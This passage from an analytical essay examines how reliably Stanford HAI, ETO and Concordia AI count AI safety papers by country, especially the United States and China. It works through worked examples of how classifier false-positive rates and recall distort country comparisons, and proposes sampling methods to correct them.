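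The country counts may be unreliable. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI counted 669 papers from the United States and 268 from China for 2024. A year later, both counts were nearly a fifth higher, although the total number of papers and all four topic counts for 2024 had not changed. Stanford HAI had evidently changed how it assigned papers to countries or obtained more complete information about the authors.

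The earlier years look odd too. The 2025 edition credits the United States with 3,158 of the 4,428 responsible AI papers from 2019 to 2024. Subtracting the 2024 figures leaves 2,489 of 3,150, so the American share would have been 79% from 2019 to 2023 and 52% in 2024. Yet Stanford HAI describes the geographic distribution as "relatively consistent" over the period. Until somebody rechecks the affiliations, the reversal is only weak evidence of a change in who does responsible AI research, and it isn't evidence about safety research in particular.

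### What the open labels could show

ETO's free dataset of labels for OpenAlex papers could answer part of the question. It records whether ETO's classifiers labeled each paper as being about AI, AI safety, cybersecurity and several other subjects. It doesn't list countries, but it identifies each paper by its OpenAlex number, so a researcher could look up the authors' countries in OpenAlex and then sort each country's AI papers into four groups. The table gives an example of a paper that should fall into each group.

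| | Labelled cybersecurity | Not labelled cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled safety | attacks on a neural network | explaining a model's decisions |
| Not labelled safety | using AI to detect network intrusions | translating between languages |

The top left group shows how much of a country's safety count is security research. If removing that group changed which country led, the ranking would depend on whether security counts as safety. The bottom left group should stay out of the count, since much of it is probably research on using AI to protect ordinary computer networks.

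ETO also labels papers about large language models. Papers with both this label and the safety label would be a rough substitute for a frontier definition. Comparing them with all safety papers would show whether a country's position depends on older work, such as research on the robustness of image classifiers.

The dataset has no labels for privacy or fairness, so a researcher would have to identify those papers some other way, perhaps by having a language model read the abstracts. Its existing labels cover only papers with an English title or abstract. Because CSET runs the safety classifier only on papers that have passed an earlier classifier, a paper on private data analysis may never get a safety label.

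Neither Stanford HAI nor ETO has published a table of safety papers by both topic and country. The two invented countries show how much the choice of topics could matter, but no published data show whether China and the United States differ in the same way.

In ETO's *The state of global AI research*, Chinese researchers appear to focus more than Americans on robotics and especially computer vision, while Americans have a slight lead in language processing. Vision researchers may be more likely to study the robustness of image classifiers, and language researchers the alignment of chatbots. If so, a frontier definition would exclude more Chinese papers than American ones. But this is a guess about safety research based on AI research as a whole.

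### ETO's country figures

ETO has released country figures for safety research three times, each time for a different six-year period. The first two releases give percentages and rounded totals, so the table's counts of American and Chinese papers for those periods are calculated from them. The worldwide total for the third release is estimated from its country figures.

| | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
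|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers worldwide | about 30,000 | about 45,000 | about 56,000 |
| American share | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| Chinese share | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| American papers | about 12,000 | about 13,500 | 11,829 |
| Chinese papers | about 3,600 | about 5,400 | 6,772 |

China's share is the same in all three releases because its output grew about as fast as the world total. The American share fell by almost half.

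Safety was also a much larger part of American AI research than of Chinese AI research. The news site Semafor, which received the first release early, reported that safety made up 5% of the 172,621 American AI papers from 2017 to 2021 and 1% of the Chinese ones. For 2017 to 2022, ETO counted about 1.2 million AI papers, 18% of them American (about 216,000) and 25% Chinese (about 300,000). On those totals, safety's share was about 5.6% in the United States and 1.2% in China. In the latest release, safety makes up about 1.5% of Chinese AI papers.

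The drop from 40% to 21% is not good evidence that the American share of safety research fell that far. The three figures cover overlapping periods, so they should change slowly. Suppose the data for 2018 to 2022 were the same in the first two releases and the field grew at a steady rate. The second release would then include about 17,000 papers from 2023, of which only about 2,400, or 14%, could be American. A fall from 40% to 14% in one year is implausible.

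Something else probably changed between the first two releases. The American share of highly cited safety papers fell from 58% to 44%, but ETO says American authors dropped "a couple percentage points" relative to Europeans. ETO may have compared the new figures with a revised version of the old ones.

Before the third release, ETO made several changes that it describes in ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*:

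- It built a new system for identifying authors' organisations and countries, which added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and corrected others. Some publication counts fell as a result.
- It removed Web of Science as a source, which cost it about 7% of its publications. ETO checked the loss and found it fairly even across regions and fields.
- It updated the model that assigns papers to research fields.

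The new affiliations may explain why the third release has fewer American safety papers than the second. Replacing 2018 with 2024 should have increased the number, because the field had grown.

Papers with no known country also distort comparisons because they seem to count toward the worldwide total. If they become more common, every country's share falls. The American, Chinese and European shares added up to 71% in the first release and 60% in the second, even before allowing for papers with authors from more than one region. The ratio of American to Chinese papers avoids this problem if affiliations are missing equally often for both countries. That ratio fell from 3.3 in the first release to 2.5 in the second and 1.7 in the third.

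The best evidence that the American lead has narrowed comes from comparing years within the third release, because it uses the same sources and methods for all of them. ETO reports that American output of safety papers grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024 and Chinese output by 365%, so the ratio of American to Chinese papers fell by about 64%. If both countries' output grew steadily, there were about 3.3 American papers for each Chinese paper in 2019 and about 1.2 in 2024.

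### ETO and Concordia on Chinese research

ETO counted 6,772 Chinese safety papers over six years, or about 94 a month. Concordia AI, whose database covers only Chinese research on frontier models, counted 18 a month in 2024. If Chinese output grew steadily at the rate in ETO's figures, ETO would have counted about 180 papers a month by 2024, ten times as many as Concordia.

False positives are unlikely to explain most of that difference. If half of ETO's papers were wrongly included, about 90 a month would remain. The definitions matter more. A Chinese paper on making a small image classifier robust to noise meets ETO's definition but not Concordia's, because it does not involve a frontier model. ETO also counts a paper as Chinese if at least one author works at a Chinese organisation, whereas Concordia at first required a substantial Chinese contribution.

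Concordia's figure is little help in comparing China with the United States, because Concordia does not count American papers. If it did, and its American count, like its Chinese count, was a tenth of ETO's, the American lead in 2024 would be about 1.2 to 1 under either definition. But if a third of the American papers in ETO's count were about frontier models, the lead under Concordia's definition would be about 4 to 1. Counting each country's papers with ETO's language model label would give a first indication of which ratio is closer to the truth.

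### Why equal error rates do not affect countries equally

Even if everyone agreed on the definition of AI safety, a classifier could still favour one country. Suppose two countries have each published 2,000 safety papers, but one has published 100,000 AI papers in total and the other 200,000. If the classifier finds 80% of the safety papers and wrongly labels 1% of the others as safety in both countries, it will count 2,580 safety papers for the first country and 3,580 for the second.

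| | Smaller country | Larger country |
|---|---|---|
| AI papers | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| True safety papers | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Safety papers found | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Other papers labelled safety | 980 | 1,980 |
| Reported safety papers | 2,580 | 3,580 |
| Reported share | 2.58% | 1.79% |

The larger country appears to have published 39% more safety papers, although both countries published the same number. It has 1,000 more false positives because it published 100,000 more papers on other subjects.

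The shares are misleading in a different way. Safety makes up 2% of AI research in the smaller country and 1% in the larger one, a true ratio of 2 to 1. False positives add nearly one percentage point to both shares, which lowers the reported ratio to 1.4 to 1.

If we know the error rates, the same correction as before recovers the true shares. It works because the labelled share is the recall multiplied by the true share, plus the false positive rate multiplied by the share of all other papers. Solving for the true share gives:

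true share = (labelled share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

The result is 2% for the smaller country. For the larger one it is (1.79 − 1) / (80 − 1), or 1%. Both come to 2,000 papers.

We can't correct ETO's figures with confidence, because nobody has measured its classifier's false positive rate on the whole corpus. But the next table shows how much that rate would matter. It applies the formula to the shares from 2017 to 2022, about 5.6% for the United States and 1.2% for China, and assumes a recall of 80% in both countries.

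| False positive rate | Corrected American share | Corrected Chinese share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.9% | 1.5% | 4.6 to 1 |
| 0.5% | 6.4% | 0.9% | 7 to 1 |
| 1% | 5.8% | 0.25% | 23 to 1 |

The American share changes only slightly, but most of the Chinese papers counted as safety research could be false positives. The false positive rate for Chinese papers can't be higher than about 1.2%, because false positives alone would then outnumber the safety papers ETO reported for China.

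### Measuring the errors in each country

The last table assumes that the classifier makes errors at the same rates for both countries, which may not be true. Chinese authors may call their safety research "trustworthy AI" or "security", so the classifier could miss more of it. If it found only 50% of the Chinese safety papers, with a false positive rate of 0.5%, the corrected Chinese share would rise from 0.9% to 1.4%, and the ratio between the two countries' shares would drop from 7:1 to 4.5:1.

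False positive rates could also differ, because the countries' other AI papers cover different topics. A computer vision paper about "robust" object detection probably looks more like safety research than a machine translation paper does, and China publishes relatively more on computer vision. The countries could also differ in how many of their papers lack an abstract.

Using one country's error rates to correct another's count can make the result worse. Suppose the false positive rate in the larger invented country were 0.5%. The classifier would label 2,590 papers there as safety papers, which is 30% too many. Correcting that count with the smaller country's rate of 1% would give about 750 papers, or 63% too few.

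An easier method is to check a random sample of the papers labelled as safety in each country. In the original example, 62% of the smaller country's 2,580 labelled papers are really about safety, compared with 45% of the larger country's 3,580. A sample of 200 papers per country would estimate each percentage to within about seven points, which should be enough to detect the difference. Multiplying each country's count by its own percentage gives about 1,600 papers for both. Using one average percentage for both countries would reduce the counts but leave the larger country's false 39% lead unchanged.

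Comparing recall is harder because missed papers are rare. In the example, they make up about four in every 1,000 rejected papers in the smaller country and two in every 1,000 in the larger one. Coders could instead test the classifier on known safety papers from each country. For China, these should include papers written in the vocabulary of trustworthy AI or security, because the classifier may be most likely to miss those.

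The coders should not see the authors' names or institutions, whichever method they use. Otherwise, a coder who expects Chinese papers to be about security might read an ambiguous abstract differently depending on where it came from.
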